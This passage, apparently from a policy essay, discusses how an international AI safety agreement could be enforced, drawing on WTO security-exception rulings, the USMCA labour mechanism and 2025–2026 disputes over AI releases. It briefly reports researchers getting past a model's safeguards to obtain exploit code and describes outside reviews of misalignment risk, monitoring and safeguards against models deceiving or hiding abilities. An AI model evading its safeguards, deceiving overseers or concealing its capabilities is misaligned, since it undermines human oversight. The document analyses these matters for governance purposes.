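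Any penalty should also leave safety rules intact. A state that retaliated by skipping its own safety tests would harm itself, much as Antigua would by taxing imports it cannot do without.

### Penalties that would suit AI

Fines address past harm because a tribunal can apply them to the whole period of the breach. A group of African WTO members proposed financial compensation in 2002, without success. Governments have sometimes agreed to pay anyway. The United States paid $3.3 million for three years of violations in the still-unresolved copyright case, and much more to Brazil over cotton.

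Collecting a fine from an unwilling state is the difficult part. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day for ignoring an interim order about a disciplinary body for judges. When Poland did not pay, the European Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. An AI agreement would have no such funds unless members created them. It could require each large developer to deposit a sum before releasing a frontier model, and the developer's government to top up the account after any deduction. Fines would then work as well for a complaining state like Antigua as for one like Brazil, because collecting them would not require a large market.

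Suspending market access for the model concerned would be more precise than a tariff on unrelated goods. It would remove the reward for releasing the model early and reduce people's exposure to it while testers did the missing work. But a small country that blocked a leading model on its own might harm its own companies more than it harmed the developer, the same problem Antigua faced. The suspension should therefore apply in every member state at once, including the developer's own. Even then, it would do little about a model whose weights people had already downloaded, or one that the developer kept for its own research.

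States could also lose privileges under the agreement. The most useful one to withdraw would probably be mutual recognition, under which members accept each other's evaluations. If a government had let a developer skip a test, other members could stop relying on that government's approvals and test its developers' models themselves. The delays and extra costs would give those developers a reason to press their government to comply. Unlike most retaliation, this would lead to more safety testing. But members should not withhold warnings about dangerous incidents, because a state with poor precautions may need them most.

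For the worst risks, all of these penalties come too late. A fine cannot undo the release of a model that helps someone start an epidemic, and a developer that expects very large profits might decide in advance that the fine is worth paying. The tribunal would need the power to order interim measures before it decided who was right, a power WTO panels do not have.

Other international courts can issue orders while a case is pending. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop the United Kingdom from starting up a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea coast while a separate tribunal considered the case. The judges ruled in less than four weeks. They did not stop the plant because they did not think the situation was urgent enough, but they ordered the two governments to exchange information about the risks and work out measures to prevent pollution. An AI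 tribunal could begin similarly by ordering a developer to share its test results within days. If the results were missing or alarming, it could postpone the release for a fixed number of weeks while independent evaluators ran the test.

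## National security exceptions: Russian transit bans and US chip controls

A government accused of breaking an AI agreement may answer that its national security required the breach. Trade law already has such a defence, in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods. A member may take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, as long as the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms or other supplies for a military establishment, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate paragraph lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to those interests. The WTO's agreements on services and intellectual property contain similar exceptions.

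What a panel may review depends on whether the words "which it considers" also apply to the three headings. If they do, a government wins as soon as it invokes the exception, because nobody else may check whether there really is a war or an emergency. No WTO panel had to decide this question until 2019.

### Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit

Relations between Russia and Ukraine collapsed in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. In January 2016, as Ukraine's trade agreement with the EU took effect, Russia stopped trucks and trains bound for Kazakhstan from entering directly from Ukraine. They had to enter through Belarus, with special seals and registration cards. Russia also banned some goods from transit unless the government of the destination country obtained an exemption. Ukraine filed a complaint at the WTO in September 2016 (DS512).

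According to the WTO panel's report, *Russia* (2019), Russia argued that only a sovereign state can decide what its security requires, and that the panel should simply note that Russia had invoked Article XXI. Russia did not try to show that the restrictions complied with ordinary trade rules. The United States supported Russia's view of Article XXI, although it had imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine. It called the dispute "non-justiciable", meaning that there were no legal criteria for judging what a state considers essential to its security. Ukraine replied that this approach would let the accused government decide its own case.

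The panel rejected the Russian and American argument and held that invoking the exception does not shield a measure from all scrutiny. It reasoned that the three headings limit the exception, and that they would limit nothing if each government decided for itself whether it met them. A panel can establish as fact whether a war or emergency exists and whether the government acted during it.

When the security exception was being drafted in 1947, an American negotiator warned other delegations that an exception for any measure related to security would "permit anything under the sun". The US delegation had considered wording that would have let each state decide whether its action fell within the exception's categories, but it proposed a narrower version. This history is awkward for the United States, which says it has always regarded the exception as a matter for each state alone to judge.

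The panel still left a good deal to the government:

| Question | Who decides | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a war or emergency, and did the government act during it? | Panel | Objective facts |
| What are the government's essential security interests? | Government | It must define them in good faith and explain them credibly |
| Does the measure protect those interests? | Mostly the government | The connection must not be implausible |
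| Is the measure necessary? | Government | None |

The good-faith test is meant to stop governments from presenting ordinary commercial interests as security interests. A government's security interests are usually obvious in a war, but the further a situation is from armed conflict or a breakdown of public order, the more precisely the government must say what it is protecting.

The panel understood an emergency to mean armed conflict, the threat of it, or a serious crisis in or around a state, and not political or economic disagreement alone. Russia's situation easily qualified because the UN General Assembly had described it as involving armed conflict. Russia said very little about its security interests, but the panel accepted this because the conflict was so close to its border. The panel also found it plausible that the transit restrictions were connected to the emergency, and Russia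 won. WTO members adopted the panel's report on 26 April 2019, according to the case note *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*.

The plausibility test is fairly weak. The panel accepted Russia's defence even though Ukraine argued that a commercial event, the start of its trade agreement with the EU, had prompted the 2016 restrictions. But a government can fail the test, as Saudi Arabia did in 2020 in a dispute with Qatar. Saudi Arabia had cut relations with Qatar and then failed to prosecute a pirate service that was broadcasting a Qatari company's sports programmes. The panel in that case agreed that there was an emergency and that security could explain why Saudi Arabia had kept the company from hiring Saudi lawyers, but it saw no plausible security reason for not prosecuting the pirates. An AI tribunal could use the same reasoning if a government cited a real conflict to excuse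 a skipped safety test that was unrelated to the conflict.

### Steel tariffs and a label of origin

After the 2019 ruling, *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, suggested that the United States and others might have to reconsider their position, but the United States did not. In 2018 it had imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, saying that imports threatened the industries its military relied on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye complained, and on 9 December 2022 panels ruled for all four. The United States had cited worldwide overproduction of steel, but the panels did not consider this an emergency in international relations.

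Later that month, another panel ruled on a US requirement that goods made in Hong Kong carry the label "China". The United States had introduced the rule in 2020 in response to China's crackdown on Hong Kong's freedoms. The panel accepted that the situation was serious. But it read "emergency" as a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations between states, and found that relations had not reached that point.

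The US government said that WTO panels had no authority to review its security decisions and that it would keep the steel tariffs. It appealed the December rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeals. In September 2024 it was still defending the Hong Kong rule at the WTO on security grounds, while Hong Kong cited the panel rulings that had rejected the American argument (Trade Law Daily's *WTO Establishes Dispute Panel in China-US IRA Dispute*, 2024).

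The American position is easier to defend for some measures than for others. A government may have intelligence it cannot share, and a panel of three trade specialists is poorly placed to assess a military threat. But in the steel cases the panels only had to decide whether overproduction was an international emergency, which required no secret information.

### China's complaint about chip controls

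In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, partly to slow the Chinese military's use of AI. China requested WTO consultations on 12 December, three days after the steel rulings (Kanth, *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*, 2022). China said the controls threatened global supply chains.

Taiwan and Russia asked to join the talks. The United States rejected Russia's request because Russia had invaded Ukraine, according to the Taipei Times (2023). In its answer to Taiwan, USTR repeated that WTO members cannot use the dispute system to review national security issues.

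The case (DS615) appears never to have moved beyond consultations. USTR still listed it in June 2026, but no panel has ruled on it. China may be holding back for the same reasons as with the AI Act. A precedent would be especially awkward for China in this case, because it has since restricted its own exports of rare earths and other minerals on security grounds.

If a panel did hear the case, the best American argument would probably be that the chips supply a military establishment "directly or indirectly". The 2019 panel suggested that this ground for an exception requires a close and genuine connection between the measure and its aim. The United States could show that developers use advanced chips to train models with military uses, and China could reply that most of the buyers are commercial companies.

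The United States would find it harder to show an emergency. Under the test in the Hong Kong case, its AI dialogue and recent summits with China would be evidence that relations had not broken down. An AI agreement should avoid penalising rivals in this way for talking to each other. Its security exception could instead depend on the danger itself, such as the theft of a model's weights, regardless of relations between the governments.

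### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone.

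The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to several weaker models, and all of them could do it. It then trained a new filter that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, and government testers examined the new safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but others could check its claim about weaker models by running the same test.

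The order's legal basis was partly the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this concern some factual support, but it found no precedent for using this ground to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The Commerce Department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

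A foreign government could have complained that the order cut its companies off from a service that American citizens could legally use. The United States would have invoked the security exception in the services agreement. Under the 2019 test, fear of Chinese military intelligence would plausibly explain a ban on Chinese users. It would explain a ban on Canadian or Japanese companies less well, though the United States could reply that a hostile intelligence service might work through a front company anywhere. No panel would have ruled in time, because the controls lasted 18 days and WTO consultations alone normally take 60.

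Foreign governments also had little information about the order, because the US government published neither its text nor the reasons for it, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department often sends companies private letters of this kind about chip exports to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never used one so broadly. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government has great power to restrict AI models but no coherent standard for when to use it (Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026).

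Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but says that the government now decides in secret when companies may release their best models. It calls on Congress to allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review. By October the government's framework for testing new models was still secret. It was unclear whether the framework would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Such a ban would make joint evaluations very difficult.

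### How an American court examined a security claim

Some people suspected that the June order was part of an older dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026 the government declared the company a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, found these measures illegal. Her ruling did not concern the export controls. NPR expected the government to contest the ruling (*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

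In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Lin compared the government's claim that Anthropic was dangerous with the government's own records and conduct, rather than trying to judge the danger herself. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three measures. Its main argument was that Anthropic could secretly access models already installed on military systems, but the government retreated from this argument once the evidence showed that the company had no such access. The Defense Department had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a threat, and was still trying to sign a contract with the company immediately afterwards.

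This is a stricter version of the good-faith test, and an AI tribunal could apply it without second-guessing intelligence agencies. If a government called a foreign model too dangerous to allow, the tribunal could ask whether that government's own ministries were still using it. But while Lin could order the government to produce its records, an international tribunal could do so only if the agreement gave it that power.

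### Security as an ordinary aim under the TBT Agreement

The TBT Agreement instead lists national security among its legitimate objectives, so a panel can compare a security rule with less restrictive alternatives, the same kind of comparison made in the tuna dispute.

When other members questioned India's telecommunications rules in the TBT Committee, India said the rules fell outside the TBT Agreement because their purpose was national security. Lachmann recounts that the United States responded by pointing to the agreement's list of objectives, which includes national security. India's argument was weak, since there would be no reason to list national security if the agreement did not cover it. In practice, though, Lachmann finds that security has become almost an informal exception in the committee, because governments that invoke it rarely discuss the measure in any depth. The agreement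 also lets members withhold information on security grounds, and judges have not settled whether a government that breaks the agreement can still rely on Article XXI.

In an AI agreement, asking about alternatives would usually protect safety. If a government said it could not let anyone test a model because the military uses it, the tribunal could ask whether officials with security clearance could run the test in a government laboratory and report only the result. If they could, secrecy would justify limiting who sees the test but not skipping it.

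### Limiting the exception in an AI agreement

An AI agreement could start with a short list of grounds for exemption, as Article XXI does, but "military use" would be too broad. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and its developer also sells its models to the public. If military use exempted a whole model, the agreement might not cover most of the leading models. The EU's AI Act limits its exemption to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An agreement could similarly exempt the details of a military deployment but require the usual tests of any model the developer also sells to the public.

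What the government wants to do should also matter. The June order restricted access to a model, which may be costly but leaves time to examine the danger. A government that cites security to excuse a skipped evaluation exposes everyone else to the risk. The agreement could let governments impose emergency restrictions at once, but have the restrictions expire after 30 days unless the government renews them and gives its reasons. It could require governments to give their reasons before claiming an exemption from testing.

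A tribunal can enforce a duty to give reasons without deciding whether the security claim is true. In 2008 the International Court of Justice ruled on France's refusal to send Djibouti the file of a criminal investigation. Their treaty let a state refuse if it considered that its essential interests were at stake. The court accepted the refusal but found that France had broken a separate duty to explain it. An AI agreement could require a government that invokes a security exception to say which capability worried it, what kind of evidence it had and what would end the restriction. That statement would commit the government to a position, which a tribunal could later compare with what the government does.

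Sometimes the reasons will depend on secret evidence. WTO panels already protect commercial secrets. In the disputes over subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, only approved people could read the most sensitive company data, under strict security rules. The panel in the Russian case also adopted rules for confidential business information. But when Russia objected that the EU had published its submission, the panel refused to treat legal arguments as inherently secret.

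State secrets need more protection. When Croatia refused to hand over military documents to the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the tribunal's appeals judges held in 1997 that national security did not give the country a blanket right to refuse. They suggested that a single judge could examine sensitive documents in private, without the other side present, and return any that were irrelevant.

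An AI tribunal could appoint one or two experts from countries outside the dispute and let the accused government reject a few candidates. The experts would go to that government's premises to read the evidence. They would then answer fixed questions, such as whether the evidence supported the stated reason and whether it concerned the version of the model in dispute. The complaining government would see only the answers and could not challenge the evidence, so the answers alone should not be enough to establish that it had broken the agreement. If the accused government refused even this procedure, the tribunal could assume that the evidence did not support its claim.

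Many AI disputes would need less secrecy than this suggests. In June, the important question was whether a technique gave people abilities they could not get from weaker models. Independent testers could have answered it without seeing any intelligence, though they would have had to keep the technique confidential.

The last option avoids judging the security claim. In 1947 an American negotiator said that a country harmed by a security measure could seek "redress of some kind" even if the measure broke no rule. Australia dropped its objections after this assurance. The WTO still allows complaints about measures that break no rule but deprive another member of benefits it expected. A country that loses such a complaint need not withdraw the measure, but the two sides should agree on an adjustment, which may include compensation.

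Nicaragua gained little from this route when it challenged an American trade embargo in the 1980s. The panel was not allowed to examine the security claim, and it made no recommendation. Permission to retaliate would not have helped Nicaragua, because the embargo had already stopped trade between the two countries.

An AI agreement could make the adjustment automatic. If a government withheld a model from testing on security grounds, other members could treat the model as untested and keep it off their markets without having to accuse the government of lying. This is probably the easiest of the four limits for a powerful state to accept. It works well for models that a company wants to sell abroad, but it does little about models that a government keeps for its own use.

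### Would states accept any limit?

There is a strong case that they would refuse all four. The United States rejected review even over steel, and AI matters far more to its armed forces. Russia took the same position on transit. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is one of the few binding treaties on the subject. It excludes national defence and does not require its parties to apply it to activities that protect national security. A government might also fear that any procedure for checking its secrets would give a rival new ways to look for them. On this view, if negotiators insist on review, the United States and China will never sign the agreement.

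But an unlimited exception would leave an AI tribunal with very little to decide. Almost every advanced model has some use in hacking, intelligence or weapons research, so a government could plausibly invoke security in nearly any dispute. Trade law functioned for decades with an unclear exception because most trade has little to do with defence and governments seldom invoked it. The 2019 panel found that past uses had mostly involved armed conflict or acute crises. Governments could not count on the same restraint in disputes over AI.

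States have also accepted limits in areas at least as sensitive. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds the United States, China and Russia, a member can demand an inspection of a suspected site in another member country. The inspected government may cover sensitive equipment and restrict where inspectors go, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. No member has requested such an inspection, so nobody knows whether a major power would allow one. Still, these governments agreed that they could limit an inspection to protect secrets but not prevent it, and negotiators could ask them to accept the same rule for AI evaluations.

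## Complaints against a single firm: Mexican factories and AI developers

A WTO panel can rule only on what governments do, but it is mostly companies that keep or break AI safety commitments. If a developer skips a test it promised to run, another country can complain only indirectly, by accusing the developer's government of failing to act. That government may have broken no rule, because none of its laws required the test.

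The United States and Mexico avoid this problem with the Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, a procedure in the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020. It lets the US government complain about one Mexican factory and penalise only that factory's goods. No other trade agreement had authorised sanctions on single facilities for violating labour rights, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* (2025). AI has no such procedure, although several recent accusations against developers would have been suited to one.

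### Google's late safety report

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental for free, without publishing anything about its safety tests. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, compiled a timeline of what followed. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card (a short report on a model's abilities, tests and limits) because the company considered the release "experimental". Days later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google appeared to have broken promises it had made to the US government and at international summits.

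Google published a short model card in mid-April and a fuller report later that month. In August, 60 British lawmakers still accused Google DeepMind of breaking the pledges it had signed at the 2024 Seoul summit, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. The testers included the British government's AI Security Institute, but Google gave the institute the model only after the release.

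A model that anybody can use has been released in the ordinary sense, and calling it experimental does not make its users safer. But the Seoul pledges set no deadline for publishing test results, so Google could argue that three weeks was soon enough. A neutral person could probably have settled this in a few days, but nobody had that job, and the model stayed available during the dispute.

The choice of target was also somewhat arbitrary. Meta and xAI had arguably published less about their safety tests, but DeepMind is based in London, where British lawmakers had the best chance of embarrassing it. Public pressure works best on companies that care about their reputation, which may not be the ones with the worst records.

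### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

The next accusation was based on a law, California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. In February 2026, a month after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the most capable model of its kind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework.

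The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework required special safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before the release. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said it was confident that it had complied, because the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

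The first question is what the framework meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. A tribunal could have compared the two readings with the text as it stood before the release. It could also have borrowed a common rule of contract law, that courts read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. That rule would stop a company from choosing the convenient meaning on launch day. It might also encourage companies to promise less, since SB 53 lets them choose their own frameworks and change them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point when he called the law's requirements a low floor.

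The second question is whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. With evidence this weak, the result would probably depend on which side had the burden of proof.

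The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. That may be proper for a prosecutor, but a group with a serious allegation may never learn whether anyone examined it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers have examined one developer much more closely, with its consent. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions in high-stakes settings. It raised its rating of this risk from very low in February to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

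METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

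This was a fairly light review, based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's checks. In mid-October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would get much the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own staff.

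The first results of closer access came in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. In the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on what was removed.

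These reviews show that inspectors can examine a developer's secrets and publish a useful judgment, including an unwelcome one. But Anthropic invited METR and negotiated the terms, and a company with more to hide could decline to invite anyone. METR also has no power to order a change.

Some breaches will also be invisible to outsiders. The same risk report disclosed that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons had been off in contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. The Next Web put the number of chats at 133 million in its headline. No campaigner could have complained about this at the time, though an employee might have.

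### How the labour mechanism works

The labour mechanism relies on insiders. Members of the US House of Representatives doubted that complaints between governments would be enough to protect Mexican workers, so in 2019 they negotiated this tougher procedure with the first Trump administration. It covers only the rights to organise and to bargain collectively, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026). The workplace must be in manufacturing, services or mining, which excludes farms, and its products must cross the border or compete with the other country's products.

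A case usually begins with a petition to the US government. Any interested party can file one, but most petitioners are unions or dismissed workers. A committee led by the US Trade Representative (USTR) and the Labor Department then has about 30 days to decide whether there is enough credible evidence.

If there is, the next step under USTR's *Chapter 31 Annex A; Facility-Specific Rapid-Response Labor Mechanism* is to ask the Mexican government to review the workplace and try to fix any problems it finds. Mexico has 10 days to agree and 45 days from the request to finish. The United States can also suspend "liquidation", the final settlement of customs duties, for goods from that workplace. USTR's *United States Seeks Mexico's Review of Alleged Denial of Workers' Rights* (2026) announced such a suspension in April 2026 for a maker of latex balloons in Guadalajara. The goods still enter the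 country, but importers do not know how much duty they will finally owe. This puts pressure on the workplace before anyone has ruled on the complaint, and the United States can easily lift the suspension if the complaint fails.

If Mexico confirms the problem, the two governments agree on a plan to fix it by a deadline. If they disagree about the facts or the plan, the United States can ask for a panel of independent labour experts, who may inspect the site. After a finding against the workplace, the United States can remove tariff benefits from its goods or impose penalties on them. It can also block goods from repeat offenders.

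The case against Akwel Juárez, a car-parts factory in Ciudad Juárez, went through every stage except the panel. A union petitioned on 24 October 2024, and the United States asked Mexico for a review on 22 November. On 6 January 2025, 45 days later, Mexico found that the factory had denied workers their rights. The repair plan ran until 31 January 2026. The company reinstated three workers with back pay and paid severance to six others. It also reorganised its personnel management, trained all its staff on a statement of neutrality in union matters, and faced sanctions under Mexican law. USTR declared the matter resolved on 28 September 2026 and told the Treasury to resume settling duties on the factory's goods. The dates come from ICPA's *Labor* (2026), a tracker kept by a trade association for customs and compliance staff.

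The mechanism's first case, at a General Motors truck plant in Silao, led to more change. In 2021 workers were voting on whether to keep their union contract when Mexican inspectors found that someone had destroyed ballots. The United States asked for a review, and the two governments agreed on a new vote with observers. The workers rejected the contract that August and elected an independent union the following February.

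### Fifty cases and three panel decisions

The United States brought 37 cases in the mechanism's first five years. ICPA counted at least 50 by 13 October 2026, about half of them in the car industry. The Congressional Research Service put the number at about 40 in August. ICPA's count is probably higher because it checks press releases as well as the official list, which has sometimes left out recent cases.

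The tracker also says that cases typically take about 75 days from the petition. That is close to the time Mexico needs to reach a finding, but repairs can take much longer:

| Workplace | Petition | Mexico's finding | Next public milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akwel Juárez, car parts | 24 October 2024 | Rights denied, 6 January 2025 | Case closed, 28 September 2026 |
| Corporación de Occidente, tyres | 28 October 2025 | No denial, 23 January 2026 | Repair plan agreed, 2 October 2026 |
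| Peñasquito, mine | 13 May 2026 | Rights denied, reported 6 August 2026 | Repair plan agreed, reported the same day |

Even so, petitioners at all three workplaces had an official finding within about three months, while a binding WTO ruling usually takes two years or more. Mexico found no violation at the tyre factory, yet the two governments agreed that the company would offer twelve dismissed workers their jobs back or severance. A government may agree to a remedy more readily if it does not have to admit that its company did wrong.

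Panels have been slower. They have decided three of the six cases that reached them. In the first, over the San Martín mine, the panel found it had no jurisdiction. The second found in August 2025 that Atento Servicios, a call-centre company, had denied workers their rights. The third inspected the Camino Rojo gold mine in December 2025 and found a severe denial of rights in March 2026. The U.S. Department of Labor (2026) said the case involved claims of violence against workers, including by known drug traffickers. An inspection seems especially valuable in such a case, because frightened witnesses may not put much in writing. The United States requested panels in the other three cases in December 2024, and ICPA had found no public result for any of them by October 2026.

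The complaints have most often helped individual workers. The American Economic Liberties Project reviewed the 32 cases that had ended by mid-2025 and found that nearly two thirds led companies to reinstate people they had fired for union activity. In seven cases the petitioning union got access to the workplace, and in five the company agreed to recognise and bargain with it. USTR reported that nearly 45,000 workers had benefited and that companies had paid more than $6 million in back pay and benefits. That averages about $130 per worker, so most of the 45,000 probably received no money.

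### Is the mechanism fair, and do its repairs last?

The mechanism applies very differently to the two countries. The United States can complain about any covered workplace in Mexico, but Mexico can complain about an American one only if it is already under an enforced order of the US National Labor Relations Board. Mexico has never brought a case. Some members of Congress defended the restriction on Mexican complaints in 2019 as an important safeguard. Mexico had also just rewritten its labour laws and promised to put them into effect, which was a reason to monitor its factories but does not explain why American factories should face less scrutiny.

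The imbalance makes it easier to suspect protectionism. When USTR opened a case against a Yokohama tyre factory in September 2026, its announcement mentioned that the company had recently closed its plant in Virginia and laid off nearly 600 Americans. The Mexican workers' complaints may be entirely justified, but a Mexican official could reasonably wonder why the Virginia closure was relevant to those complaints.

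The San Martín decision left unclear how old a violation can be and still fall within the agreement's jurisdiction. A strike at the mine had begun in 2007, long before the agreement existed. Respecting the limit on jurisdiction was reasonable, since Mexico had agreed to complaints under its reformed labour laws. An AI agreement would need to settle this question in advance, because developers will already have many models on the market when it takes effect. It could cover every model still in use, whatever its release date, but apply only to conduct after the agreement took effect.

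Critics also doubt that the repairs last. Most cases since 2023 have not produced a new union or a new contract, and half of those concluded by mid-2025 ended as "resolved during review". The agreement does not make clear whether a case that ends this way counts as a first offence when penalties rise for repeat offenders. According to the American Economic Liberties Project, the Atento decision showed that neutrality statements and staff training had not brought lasting change. Governments still rely on both, and USTR's *United States Announces Successful Resolution of Rapid Response Labor Mechanism Matter* (2026) lists a neutrality statement first among the repairs at a Yazaki car-parts factory.

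Union officials disagree about how much this matters. Jason Wade of the United Auto Workers thinks the mechanism helps workers exceptionally quickly, but that even a thousand cases could not raise Mexican wages fast enough. Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers says it has not significantly changed conditions for the Mexican working class. They are mostly answering different questions. The evidence supports Wade on individual workers who lost their jobs and Davis on the country as a whole, because a procedure that handles about eight workplaces a year could hardly transform conditions nationwide.

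The mechanism remains in force, but its future is uncertain. In July 2026 the United States declined to renew the USMCA for another 16 years, so the three countries must review it annually until they renew it or it expires in 2036. Labour is on the agenda of the US–Mexican talks, but the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told senators that difficult subjects, including labour, would probably need more work in 2027. The second Trump administration has cut funding for the Labor Department bureau that monitors Mexican compliance, but the administration has kept bringing cases, including three against car-industry suppliers between 25 September and 13 October.

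### A petition about an AI model

An AI version could let researchers, employees and customers petition any member government about a particular model. Officials would have about a week to screen out weak complaints before sending the rest to the developer's government, which would examine the developer's records and report within perhaps three weeks. The labour mechanism's 45 days would be too long because a developer might replace a model within months.

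The petition would have to allege something an inspector could check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are planning to verify and audit AI companies before there is anything suitable to verify. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and the science of whether people might lose control of AI is young. This is a serious problem for a petition alleging that a model is unsafe, but much less of one for a petition alleging that a developer skipped a test, published its report late or switched off a safeguard. Labour panels likewise examine whether a company fired people for organising, not whether it is a good employer.

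The inspectors would need logs showing which tests the developer ran, when it ran them, and what results it had when it approved the release. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, they could have checked whether anyone at OpenAI had interpreted the framework the company's way before the launch. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a possible model for protecting commercial secrets. The developer could ask the inspectors to leave sensitive details out of the public report, and the inspectors would disclose whether their findings depended on those details. But an accused company could not have the veto that Anthropic held over the first METR review.

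Repairs would need a deadline and a check that they worked. Staff training would be as weak a remedy at an AI company as at a call centre. A developer that skipped a test should run it with an outside evaluator present. If it fired an employee for reporting the omission, it should reinstate that person with back pay, the repair that the labour mechanism has achieved most often. Reinstatement could matter more in AI than in a factory, because only a few people may know what a developer left out.

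Officials should also publish their reasons for rejecting petitions. Unions and others filed 56 petitions in the labour mechanism's first five years, a figure that became public only through a freedom of information request. The public still cannot see why officials rejected some of them, so later petitioners cannot learn from earlier mistakes. The number of petitions also suggests that a procedure can be open to any interested party without being overwhelmed. AI might attract more complaints per company, including some from rivals, so officials would have to screen them strictly.

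### What regulators can already do

A petition would only be as useful as the authority that received it. The EU's AI Office and American state attorneys general already have some of the necessary powers:

| | US–Mexico labour mechanism | EU AI Office | US state attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case | Any interested party, by petition | The office itself, after a complaint from a business that builds on the model, an alert from its scientific panel or its own monitoring | The attorney general; others can only send evidence |
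| How it gets evidence | Review by Mexico, then possibly a site visit | Demands for documents and its own tests of the model | Demands for records and evidence in lawsuits |
| Strongest measure | Blocking a repeat offender's goods | Ordering a developer to withdraw a model, and fines | Civil penalties and court orders |

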